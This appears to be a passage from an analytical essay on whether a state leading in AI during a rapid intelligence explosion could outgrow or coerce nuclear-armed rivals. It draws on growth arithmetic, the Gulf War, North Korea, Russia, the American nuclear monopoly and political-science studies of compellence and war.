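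This agrees with Davidson's first guess and is based on firmer data. But it applies to an economy in which machines already do all the work, so it leaves out the time needed to get there. It also assumes current production methods, which superintelligent engineers might improve. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. If growth rose from 3 to 6 per cent a year, output would double every 12 years and a six-month lead would mean only about 3 per cent more output.

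A leader in software might not lead in industry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that authoritarian countries could expand their industry faster by reinvesting more of their output or ignoring environmental rules. A modest difference in growth rate would be enough for a rival to catch up. If two countries started with equal industry and the leader doubled its industry every 12 months, a rival that began six months later but doubled every 10 months would catch up three years after the leader began.

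A larger economy isn't necessarily more technologically advanced, but some claims about its military value assume that it is. The summary of Forethought's interview *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the idea that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological advantage, enough for military dominance. If output doubles every 30 years, a country with twice its rival's output is in one sense where the rival will be in 30 years. But by that reasoning, the United States would be 90 years ahead of Britain, because its economy is about eight times as large. Treating extra output as a technological lead makes more sense when the output comes from better technology than when it comes from having more people.

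### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thought a lead of one to three years would then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he wrote, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

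Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. Aschenbrenner attributes its defeat in a 100-hour ground war to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave it guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

The comparison gives a rough way to convert a lead in months into a lead in ordinary years of progress.

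| Lead | At 10 times the ordinary pace | At 50 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.7 years | 8 years | 17 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 100 years | 200 years |

If a century of progress took a decade, ten times the ordinary pace, a Gulf War advantage would take two to three years to build, which matches Aschenbrenner's longer estimate. Six months would be enough only if military technology advanced 40 to 60 times as fast as usual. Kokotajlo's example used a factor of 100. He wrote that over the past century a 20-year lead in military technology was arguably enough for a country as small as Israel to beat one as large as the United States, and that anyone who doubted this could assume a 40-year lead instead.

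The coalition won the Gulf War with conventional weapons, against a state that had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state that suffered a similar defeat in the field could still have destroyed cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably also let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, but the Gulf War is not evidence of that. The coalition had spent years producing its weapons and training people to use them. A state that had merely invented such weapons six months before its rival would not have had the same advantage.

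Aschenbrenner partly avoids this problem, because his examples of what the first superintelligences could do need little manufacturing. They include hacking that shuts down a rival's forces, small drone swarms that threaten to kill its leaders and their families, and engineered diseases. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives some support to the point about drones, calculating that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. But their small size doesn't mean they could be developed quickly, and someone would still have to get them to their targets. All these attacks would threaten the survival of a nuclear-armed state's regime, and unless they also disabled its arsenal, they would invite the retaliation that outgrowing is meant to avoid.

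*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that discussions of a decisive lead often compare the leader with the wrong opponent. The leader would face a rival whose AI is only slightly behind its own, rather than a state with today's AI, which it might well be able to dominate. If AI capability is divided into levels, it might take level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15, and no one-level lead would be decisive. Those who want to race seem to assume instead that there is a level N whose owner can dominate everyone at level N − 1.

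An intelligence explosion could carry the leader up many levels before the laggard advanced. If each level is one doubling, a six-month lead amounts to 1.5 levels if doublings take four months and 20 levels if they take nine days. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an explosion could open a large gap, but reply that a state can dominate others only if it controls its AI. Faster and less cautious development makes it more likely that nobody controls the AI.

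This reply offers the laggard little comfort, since AI that had escaped its makers could be as dangerous to it as to the leader. But it does mean that the leader might have to use part of its lead on safety. Aschenbrenner says that a country might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and that a two-month lead would leave no margin for this. Even a six-month lead would be gone after such a pause. A lead of months can therefore be decisive only if the leader is confident that its most powerful systems are safe while it is moving fastest, or is willing to use them without that confidence.

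Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't treat any of their considerations as conclusive. They also cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that each addition of data and computing power improves AI by less than the last, so advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it. But better algorithms might not have the same diminishing returns, so an AI that found them could still pull ahead.

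### How fast AI is improving and how far rivals trail

One measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025) reported that this length was doubling about every seven months for tasks related to machine learning. Progress has since been faster. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months on a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires AI to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half. A six-month lead would mean AI that can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as a rival's if the length doubles every seven months, 2.7 times as long if it doubles every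 4.2 months, and about four times as long if it doubles every 89 days.

A feedback loop would shorten the doubling time, but so would spending more on chips and researchers. The trend therefore cannot show by itself that AI is speeding up AI research. The tests also use well-defined tasks, whereas real researchers have to choose what to work on, coordinate with colleagues and wait days for experiments to finish. An AI system that could do tasks twice as long would not necessarily make a laboratory twice as productive, let alone an army twice as strong.

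Estimates of the gap between the United States and China have depended heavily on what the estimator counts. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. He expected that within a few years America's advantage in algorithms would be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. If effective training compute grows tenfold a year, that is a lead of one to two years. He judged Huawei's Ascend 910B to be only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance for its price, a gap of about four to six months at the same growth rate. China could make up for worse chips by spending more on them.

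Those figures were one analyst's forecast for a period that has now partly passed, and both countries' chips and models have changed since. Even an up-to-date comparison of published models would show only how long one country's developers took to match the other's test scores, and it could miss models that a company had built but not released. Kokotajlo expects the gap between companies' internal and released models to grow during an intelligence explosion, when the leading company would keep its best AI for itself and sell only its second best. A rival that looked three months behind on public tests might then be much further behind. Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model each country has the chips to run.

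Theft could quickly narrow the software gap. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to raise them to level four or five. In 2024 Aschenbrenner called it essentially trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories. He feared that China would steal an automated AI researcher and use it to start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps with fewer precautions and therefore faster.

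A laggard that stole the leader's best model every three months would never be much more than three months behind in software, however slow its own research was. With doublings every nine days, though, three months would still mean a roughly thousandfold gap. The thief would also get only the software. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run only about a tenth as many copies, and it would need people or AI systems capable of improving on the stolen model. Better security could prevent such theft altogether. AI will help companies find weaknesses in their defences and help intruders exploit them, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that nobody yet knows which side will benefit more.

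Aschenbrenner thought China could get back into contention by combining theft with construction. He expected the largest training clusters to be limited less by chips than by industrial capacity, especially the capacity to generate the 100 gigawatts of electricity a trillion-dollar cluster would need. Over the previous decade, China had built about as much new generating capacity as the United States had in total, while American capacity had barely grown. The same industrial strength would help China later, when countries began turning AI into robots and weapons.

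### From a new design to a usable force

Turning an idea for a weapon into a usable force takes design, testing, construction, purchasing and training. AI could shorten design the most. It could also reduce physical testing by running many tests in simulation, reusing old data and planning the remaining trials so that engineers learned as much as possible from each. Engineers would still need some physical trials, because a weapon can fail in ways that its designers never thought to simulate. They would also have to run some trials in sequence, because they need the result of one before they can prepare the next.

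Construction and energy would take longer. AI could plan a site and direct its workers, but until good robots were plentiful, people would still have to pour the concrete and install the machines. Aschenbrenner complains that environmental reviews, permits and regulation can hold up American projects for a decade. A frightened government could waive many of these rules, so this part of the delay is largely a political choice. The government would still need turbines, transformers and cables from factories that were short of capacity. Robots could eventually relieve these shortages, but existing factories would have to build the first robots.

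Buying weapons and learning to fight with them depend more on institutions. AI could draft contracts and compare bids in minutes, but legislatures approve budgets on fixed schedules, and officials may distrust systems they do not understand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration in technology to technology advancing at its usual speed while people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Officers would then have to write doctrine for weapons that might be obsolete before their troops had learned to use them.

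A largely automated force could avoid much of this, because its commanders could send new tactics to every drone as a software update, without retraining anyone. Insisting on human command would slow a state's efforts to turn its lead into military power, so the state that adopted AI weapons fastest might be the one most willing to remove people from decisions. Removing them would also increase the risk of losing control or starting a war by accident.

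Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe (2023), who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that states would quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has advanced comparatively slowly, so whoever leads in AI might know how to build better weapons long before they could build enough of them.

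The atomic bomb shows how quickly a determined state can sometimes build and use a new weapon. The United States dropped the first one on Japan about three years after launching the Manhattan Project and three weeks after its first test. It could use the bomb so soon partly because it already had bombers and crews that could deliver it. A new weapon that works with existing forces can be useful almost at once, even in small numbers, but a drone army that had to replace most of a country's forces would take much longer.

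A lead can survive these delays. Suppose the leader invents a weapon six months before the laggard and both need two years to put it into service. The leader will have it after 24 months and the laggard after 30, so the leader alone has it for six months. If the laggard learns from the leader's tests and needs only 18 months, both will have the weapon at the same time. If the leader's better AI cuts its delay to one year while the laggard still needs two, the leader alone has the weapon for 18 months. Long delays also give rivals more time to notice what is coming and steal the designs.

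How much the leader could do with such a window depends on how fast it could produce the weapon. If its factories doubled their output every year, it could increase production 2.8-fold over an 18-month window, before the laggard had the weapon. If they doubled it every three months, production would increase 64-fold.

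## How much have stronger states been able to force on nuclear-armed ones?

A state that is the only one with a new weapon still has to turn that advantage into concessions from other states. No state has yet had a decisive lead in AI, but very unequal states have confronted each other many times since 1945, and some of the weaker ones had nuclear weapons.

### North Korea

The United States and South Korea together produce more than $30 trillion a year. Estimates of North Korea's output are unreliable, but they put it at around $30 billion, roughly a thousandth as much. This gap is wider than the one Davidson imagines, where a leader with 99 per cent of world output produces about a hundred times as much as everyone else combined.

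For more than three decades the United States has demanded that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons programme. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. After further tests, the UN Security Council banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood and capped the country's oil imports. Donald Trump tried threats in 2017 and then summits. He met Kim Jong Un in Singapore in June 2018, in Hanoi in February 2019 and briefly in the demilitarised zone in June 2019, according to Fakti's *Trump* (2026).

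North Korea made only small, reversible concessions. It paused its nuclear and long-range missile tests and blew up tunnels at its test site, but it resumed long-range launches in 2022. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more.

By late 2026 the United States, the stronger side, was offering North Korea concessions just to get a meeting. The Straits Times' *US, South Korean officials see little chance of Trump-Kim meeting in 2026* (2026) reports that Washington had scaled back military exercises with South Korea and offered talks without preconditions, while North Korean state media suggested that Kim might want relief from sanctions first. When Trump toured Asia in November, Kim visited a ski resort, a sacred mountain and a naval university. The Standard's *Why Kim didn't meet Trump,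 despite the hype* (2026) calls this a calculated snub. Days later Kim toured plants that make nuclear material and called for more weapons, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026).

The official American demand is still complete denuclearisation, which Washington, Seoul and Tokyo reaffirmed a few weeks before the trip, but it may be softening. The Iranian site Javan Online, in *North Korea Did Not Answer Trump's Letters and Calls* (2026), summarised a Wall Street Journal report that American officials had considered offering, in return for limits on testing, a statement that would neither recognise North Korea as a nuclear state nor call for it to dismantle its programme. This is a second-hand account of an idea that was never carried out, but if it is accurate, the United States may have been willing to stop pressing its main demand.

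It is harder to say how much of this North Korea owes to its bombs. The United States did not attack before North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 either. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, and its officials expected a war to devastate Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery. China has long kept the North Korean economy going, and Russia now gives North Korea economic and military support in return for help in the war against Ukraine. Nuclear weapons made attacking North Korea more dangerous, especially once it had missiles that might reach American cities, but they added to protection the country already had.

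### Russia

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy gave Russia as his main example of how little leverage wealth provides. He put the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's. The ratio is closer to four or five after adjusting for lower Russian prices. The adjusted figure is the better measure for soldiers and artillery shells because Russia pays for them in roubles. Even so, Russia's opponents in the war over Ukraine include most of the world's rich countries, and their combined economies are far larger than Russia's on either measure.

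The United States and its allies demanded that Russia end its invasion and withdraw. They froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cut major banks off from international payments, restricted exports of advanced technology and armed Ukraine. After nearly five years of war, Russia is asking for more than it did at the start. Averre (2026), in *Putin’s Ukraine peace plan*, compares its current position with the draft treaties it published in December 2021, which would have closed NATO to new members and pulled the alliance's forces back to their 1997 positions. Russia has revived those demands and now also claims the whole of four Ukrainian regions, including land its army has never taken. According to Fakti's *Russia Calls for a New Security Architecture in Europe*, it also wants limits on Ukraine's armed forces and an end to Western arms deliveries.

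Much of the bargaining is over what Ukraine might give up. President Zelensky said American negotiators had asked whether Ukraine would leave the rest of the Donbas in return for NATO membership, but the White House has not confirmed this. Fakti's *Sikorski* (2026) reports that Ukraine has offered a ceasefire along the current front line, and that Britain, France and Germany supported this position in June 2026.

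Russia has not won these demands with its arsenal either. NATO rejected the 2021 drafts, and Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, kept fighting through repeated Russian nuclear threats. The threats did more to keep other states out of the war. President Biden refused to send American troops because he thought a direct clash with Russia would mean a third world war, and he held back longer-range missiles for many months. Russia's nuclear weapons have therefore limited what richer states would do to it but have not made anyone obey it, roughly as the distinction between deterrence and compellence would predict.

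### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only state with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This is the closest precedent for a temporary lead in a decisive technology, but it is not direct evidence about coercing a nuclear-armed state, because the Soviet Union did not yet have nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union made a series of gains during the American nuclear monopoly, as communist governments consolidated their power across eastern Europe, including in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and inspect every country before the United States gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and continued developing its own bomb. It did withdraw its troops from northern Iran in the spring of 1946, after American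 protests and a complaint to the United Nations. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

During the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain in July 1948. A B-29 had dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, but the ones sent to Britain had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had supplied the city for almost a year, so it is unclear whether the bombers made any difference.

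The weakness of the American arsenal explains much of this restraint. According to declassified figures, the United States had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947, about 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. Crews needed days to assemble each one, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning western Europe. The United States had sent most of its army home after 1945, so the Soviet Union could retaliate by invading western Europe even before it had a bomb.

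American leaders also misjudged how long they had. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949. A government that expects to stay ahead for four more years has less reason to take a terrible step now.

Some Americans wanted to use their country's nuclear advantage while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country it wasn't firmly allied with have atomic weapons. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a public speech suggesting a war to compel cooperation for peace, which the government disowned. A few days later the Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet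 Union's atomic sites in a week. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1989) that officials took such ideas more seriously than later accounts suggested and worried constantly about losing their nuclear advantage. Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel traced the same debate from 1945 to 1955 in "War for Peace" (1990).

Trachtenberg's account helps distinguish American restraint from a lack of capability. When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, American leaders wanted to avoid a wider conflict partly because they did not feel ready for one. They became more willing to risk escalation as rearmament went on. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 bombs, while the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many and few ways of delivering them to American cities. The United States was therefore better placed to win a nuclear war several years after its monopoly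 ended than at any time during it.

Eisenhower wondered in a 1953 memorandum whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war with the Soviet Union at the best moment, but his administration formally rejected preventive war the following year. By then, a shortage of bombs no longer fully explained American restraint. American leaders had moral objections to a surprise attack, feared for their European allies and did not know how they would govern a ruined Soviet Union afterwards. Even a few Soviet bombs on American cities would have been a disaster.

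This precedent gives only moderate support to sceptics of decisive strategic advantage. It shows that a government can let its lead lapse even when it expects its rival to become much more dangerous. But the leader in AI might have less bloody options than the United States had in the early 1950s, when the main alternative to coexistence was killing millions of people. An American president who could have quietly disabled the Soviet bomb programme without a war might well have done so.

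### Nuclear weapons and the success of threats

Individual cases can mislead, so political scientists have also looked for patterns across many disputes. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann asked whether nuclear-armed states are better at compellence in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and in *Standoffs* (2017), a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion. They used 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force. Some demands came from several states together, so the episodes contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

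| Challenger | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Had nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Had no nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 16% |
| All other pairs | 33% |

After allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and the history between the two states, they found no statistically significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers. Nuclear challengers also did not take more risks. They staged some kind of military demonstration 78 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for non-nuclear challengers.

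*Standoffs* finds that, on one measure, nuclear states pick easier fights than other states, which counts against the obvious objection that they may pick harder ones. Territory or leadership was at stake in 51 per cent of the demands by nuclear challengers, compared with 72 per cent of those by other states. Many of the nuclear challengers' failures involved small demands on weak countries. For example, American threats did not get North Korea to release the crew of the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, or Iran to release the US embassy staff in 1979.

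But a success rate does not show how much a state gained. A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva imagined strong states that demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute and weak states that demand 30 per cent, with half of each group's demands succeeding. The strong states then win 45 per cent on average and the weak ones 15, although their success rates are identical. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the book, Kyle Beardsley argued that states that are ambitious or have hostile neighbours are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could distort any comparison with states that never needed them.

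Matthew Kroenig's conclusion seems to contradict theirs. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he studied 52 pairs of opponents in 20 crises where both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the side with more of them was more likely to win. He argues that the superior side would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore accept a higher risk of one. In the inequality that governs how hard a leader should press, nuclear superiority lowers C, just as partial missile defences would. In a later version of the analysis, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he reported that superior states were more than ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals.

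Kroenig's data come from a general database of international crises, and *Standoffs* notes that about 85 per cent of the crisis entries in that database contain no coercive threat. The database lists the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country demanded anything of the other. On Duck of Minerva, Kroenig replied to his critics that the database has stood the test of time and that his result holds under many different checks.

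*Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins and colleagues, re-analysed his data and called the result "extremely unrobust", because it depended on how he coded certain variables and which statistical model he chose. The paper found stronger evidence that an assured second strike matters. That would fit the view that a laggard is safe as long as its arsenal can survive, however many weapons the leader has. But 52 pairs from 20 crises are too few to settle the question, particularly when pairs from the same crisis are not independent. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), Bell and Macdonald point out that different studies have found that nuclear superiority has no effect, a limited effect or a substantial one. They argue that such disagreement should be expected if nuclear crises do not all work in the same way.

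Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser think both camps have counted the wrong cases, because a nuclear-armed state can make a demand without making a nuclear threat. In *Compelling with the Bomb?* (2024), they counted only demands backed by an explicit or tacit threat to use nuclear weapons, and found ten since 1945. Three plausibly succeeded, against Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962 and China in 1969. Three successes in ten cases are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

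Their explanation of why threats succeed matters more for AI than the percentage does. In most crises, each side knows roughly how strong the other is. Governments that expect to lose tend to back down early, so those still in the crisis are well matched, and strength no longer predicts who will win. The exception is a threat that the target could not have anticipated. Japan entered the war without knowing that its enemy would have atomic bombs, so it had to reconsider when they suddenly appeared. Downes and Glaser repeated this argument in the version published in *Security Studies* in June 2026. A fast takeoff could create many such surprises. A state that is behind in AI might enter a dispute expecting its rival to have one level of capability and face quite a different one a few months later.

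Japan could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, though. These studies were mostly designed to test whether nuclear weapons help the state making demands, whereas an AI leader needs to know whether they help the state resisting. There is much less evidence on that question. *Standoffs* lists about 40 failed threats by nuclear-armed challengers, of which only four had a nuclear-armed target: two Soviet demands on China in 1969, another in 1979 and an Indian demand on Pakistan in 2001. Beardsley and Victor Asal, whose work Downes and Glaser summarise, found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail in crises when only they had the weapons, and that the advantage shrank or vanished when both sides had them.

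The Soviet demands of 1969 are the most useful of these cases because the nuclear imbalance was great. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and could hardly have reached Moscow with one. After Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed river island, the Soviet Union threatened war and hinted at nuclear strikes. China agreed to negotiate over the border but did not give up the island. Downes and Glaser count this as a Soviet success, while Sechser and Fuhrmann call it a feeble one.

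The Cuban missile crisis produced a larger concession. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962, when the United States had about eight times as many warheads. In return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. The Soviet missiles were a new deployment on a distant island, and neither case involved a nuclear state surrendering its established territory, its government or its weapons.

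### Sanctions and seized territory

Economic pressure works more often than its reputation suggests, provided the demand is modest. In the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues judged that about a third of twentieth-century sanctions at least partly succeeded. The rate was about half for modest policy changes, such as the release of a prisoner, and around 30 per cent for major ones. In 1997, however, Robert Pape had re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. In most of the others, he found that force had decided the matter or that the target had never really conceded.

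Nuclear-armed targets do not appear to have given in more easily. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in 1998 but lifted most of them by the end of 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, although neither country had disarmed. South Africa is a possible exception, as it dismantled its six finished bombs while under sanctions for apartheid. But it did so as Soviet and Cuban influence in the region receded and its white government prepared to give up power. Nobody had publicly demanded that it give up the bombs, because it did not reveal their existence until 1993.

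Demands may also be the wrong tool. Daniel Altman found that states usually take territory from one another by fait accompli, seizing the land first and leaving the owner to decide whether to fight for it. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports that he counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016, compared with only 13 public threats that persuaded a state to hand over territory. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), his book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the data to 175 attempted conquests up to 2024. Large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but small ones have continued.

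These results support the theory behind salami tactics, but Altman also found that many wars since 1945 began with a seizure whose planners wrongly expected the victim to accept it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, which draws on his work, argues that states base decisions about seizures far more on the interests involved and the political value of the land than on the military balance. If that is correct, better weapons alone would not greatly increase the number of seizures a leader could safely make.

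### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

Several states have attacked territory or forces that belonged to a nuclear power.

| Date | Attack | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 1973 | Egypt and Syria attack land that Israel had occupied in 1967 | Israel wins a conventional war |
| April 1982 | Argentina seizes the Falkland Islands | Britain retakes them with conventional forces |
| May 1999 | India discovers Pakistani troops on its side of the Kashmir ceasefire line, near Kargil | India drives them back without crossing the line |
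| August 2024 | Ukraine invades Russia's Kursk region | Russia retakes nearly all of it by the following spring |
| June 2025 | Ukrainian drones attack bombers at air bases deep inside Russia | Russia intensifies its missile and drone attacks |

The Kargil war came a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons. Pakistan sent soldiers disguised as militants to occupy mountain posts that Indian troops left empty in winter. Its planners apparently expected nuclear weapons to stop India from responding strongly, an example of the stability–instability paradox. India responded with artillery, infantry and air strikes, but ordered its pilots not to cross the ceasefire line. After about two months and hundreds of deaths on each side, Pakistan withdrew under American pressure. Both governments had acted as though a piece of the front line was worth a small war but not a large one.

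Ukraine tested the threshold more severely when its troops crossed into Kursk on 6 August 2024. At one point they held more than 1,000 square kilometres, the first foreign occupation of Russian soil since the Second World War. Russia's government played down the invasion as a provocation, even though such territory is a vital interest according to the textbook account. It took months to gather enough troops, including thousands of North Koreans, to reverse the invasion. In November 2024, Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to allow a nuclear response to a conventional attack that posed a critical threat to its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

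The drone attack of 1 June 2025 came after that revision. Ukraine had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them close to the bases. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and roughly half of those destroyed. Many were long-range bombers of a kind that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's doctrine also lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation as possible grounds for nuclear use. But the raid left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched, so it did not threaten the country's ability to retaliate. In November 2026 Jared Kushner, one of the American negotiators, blamed a delay in peace talks on an alleged Ukrainian attack on Putin's residence. Fakti found no independent confirmation of the attack.

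These cases show that an attack across a nuclear state's border can fall well short of provoking nuclear use. A nuclear state may tolerate the temporary loss of some of its land, and even the destruction of some of its nuclear delivery aircraft, if it can still respond conventionally. Declaring land part of the homeland does not make a nuclear threat to defend it credible either. Russia annexed four Ukrainian regions in September 2022, and within weeks it was losing the west bank of the Dnipro at Kherson.

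That episode may have come closer to nuclear use than the later attacks on Russia itself. *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*, a dramatic newsletter essay on the crisis, says American intelligence heard senior Russian officers discussing when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon. About 30,000 Russian troops had their backs to the river, and the bridges across it were damaged. Russia got them out in November, and the danger passed. If the essay is right, Russia was more worried about suddenly losing an army, and what that might mean for the regime, than about the legal status of the land.

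Who is attacking may matter as much as what they attack. Most successful attacks on nuclear states have come from states too weak to conquer them. Ukraine, for example, could not have marched from Kursk to Moscow, so Russia could wait. If the same number of American soldiers had crossed the same border, the Kremlin would have had to consider whether a full invasion was coming. An AI leader would usually resemble the United States in this example. Even its smallest seizure of land would come from a state capable of taking everything, and its rival could not rely on conventional forces to win the land back.

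### How far the record applies to an AI lead

North Korea shows that having a far larger economy does not necessarily let a state control a nuclear-armed one, but economic size is only part of what a fast takeoff might provide. North Korea can copy or buy fairly modern technology from China and Russia, and its missiles do not have to be as good as American ones to reach an American city. A state with a 50-year technological lead would be in a different position, and no state has ever had that large a lead over a nuclear-armed rival.

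The weaker states also had help. China and Russia have kept North Korea supplied, and China and India have bought the oil that Russia could no longer sell in Europe. American sanctions would presumably have hurt more without those buyers. If an AI leader outgrew the whole world, it would outgrow every possible patron too. The patrons might still pool their resources, but their economies would no longer be comparable to the leader's. If the leader pulled ahead of only one rival, other states would probably keep helping the weaker side, as they do today.

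Stronger states have also rarely used all their power, which makes the record harder to interpret, because a demand may have failed only because it mattered little to the state making it. The United States never blockaded Russia's ports or sent its own forces to Ukraine. But nuclear weapons were part of the reason for that restraint, so the restraint is itself some evidence that they deter. The fate of states without nuclear weapons also suggests this. The United States and its allies overthrew the governments of Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011, in Libya's case after it had given up its nuclear programme, but they have never invaded a nuclear-armed state to remove its government. Other explanations remain possible, because there are only nine nuclear-armed states today and most are large or have powerful allies.

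The record is most discouraging for a leader that wants only to pass Pimpale's test, by stopping its rivals from developing stronger technology. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in the late 1940s, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. It considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964, but decided against it. It later failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

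Nearly all of this evidence is about open demands, sanctions and armed attacks, so it is more relevant to the claim that an AI leader could coerce a nuclear state than to Davidson's claim that it could outgrow one.

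## Would rivals act before the lead became decisive?

To outgrow its rivals, a state needs years without interference. Davidson's argument leaves out whether other countries would use force, and the small nation in Kokotajlo's example dominates the world only if nobody attacks or blockades it. But a government that sees itself falling too far behind to catch up has a reason to act early, while the leading state still has to take its threats seriously.

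### A promise the leader cannot make

War destroys things that both sides could have shared. Fearon (1995) therefore argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that, under very broad conditions, both sides would prefer some peaceful bargain to fighting. He thought rational states could fail to reach one for essentially two reasons. They may have private information about their own strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may face a commitment problem, in which the side growing stronger cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises later.

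Suppose a leader and a laggard have to divide 10 units of something each year for ten years. If they fight now, the laggard has an even chance of winning everything, worth 50 units on average, but would lose 20 units in the war, leaving 30. By next year the leader's AI will have cut the laggard's chance of winning to 5 per cent. If the laggard waits, the leader can give it at most 10 units this year, and after that the laggard can expect little more than 5 per cent of the remaining 90. Waiting is therefore worth about 14.5 units, so the laggard does better by fighting. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the laggard 40 units spread over the ten years, but the laggard knows that the leader would have no reason to honour it after the first year.

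Oscar Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this argument to superintelligence. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that states usually keep treaties because other countries can punish them for breaking one, but nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining such an advantage, though one reader who had also studied the question put the chance below 10 per cent. In his view, a rival's superintelligence is not intolerable in itself, because a lagging state would gladly accept a share of the new wealth instead of risking nuclear war if anyone could guarantee that share.

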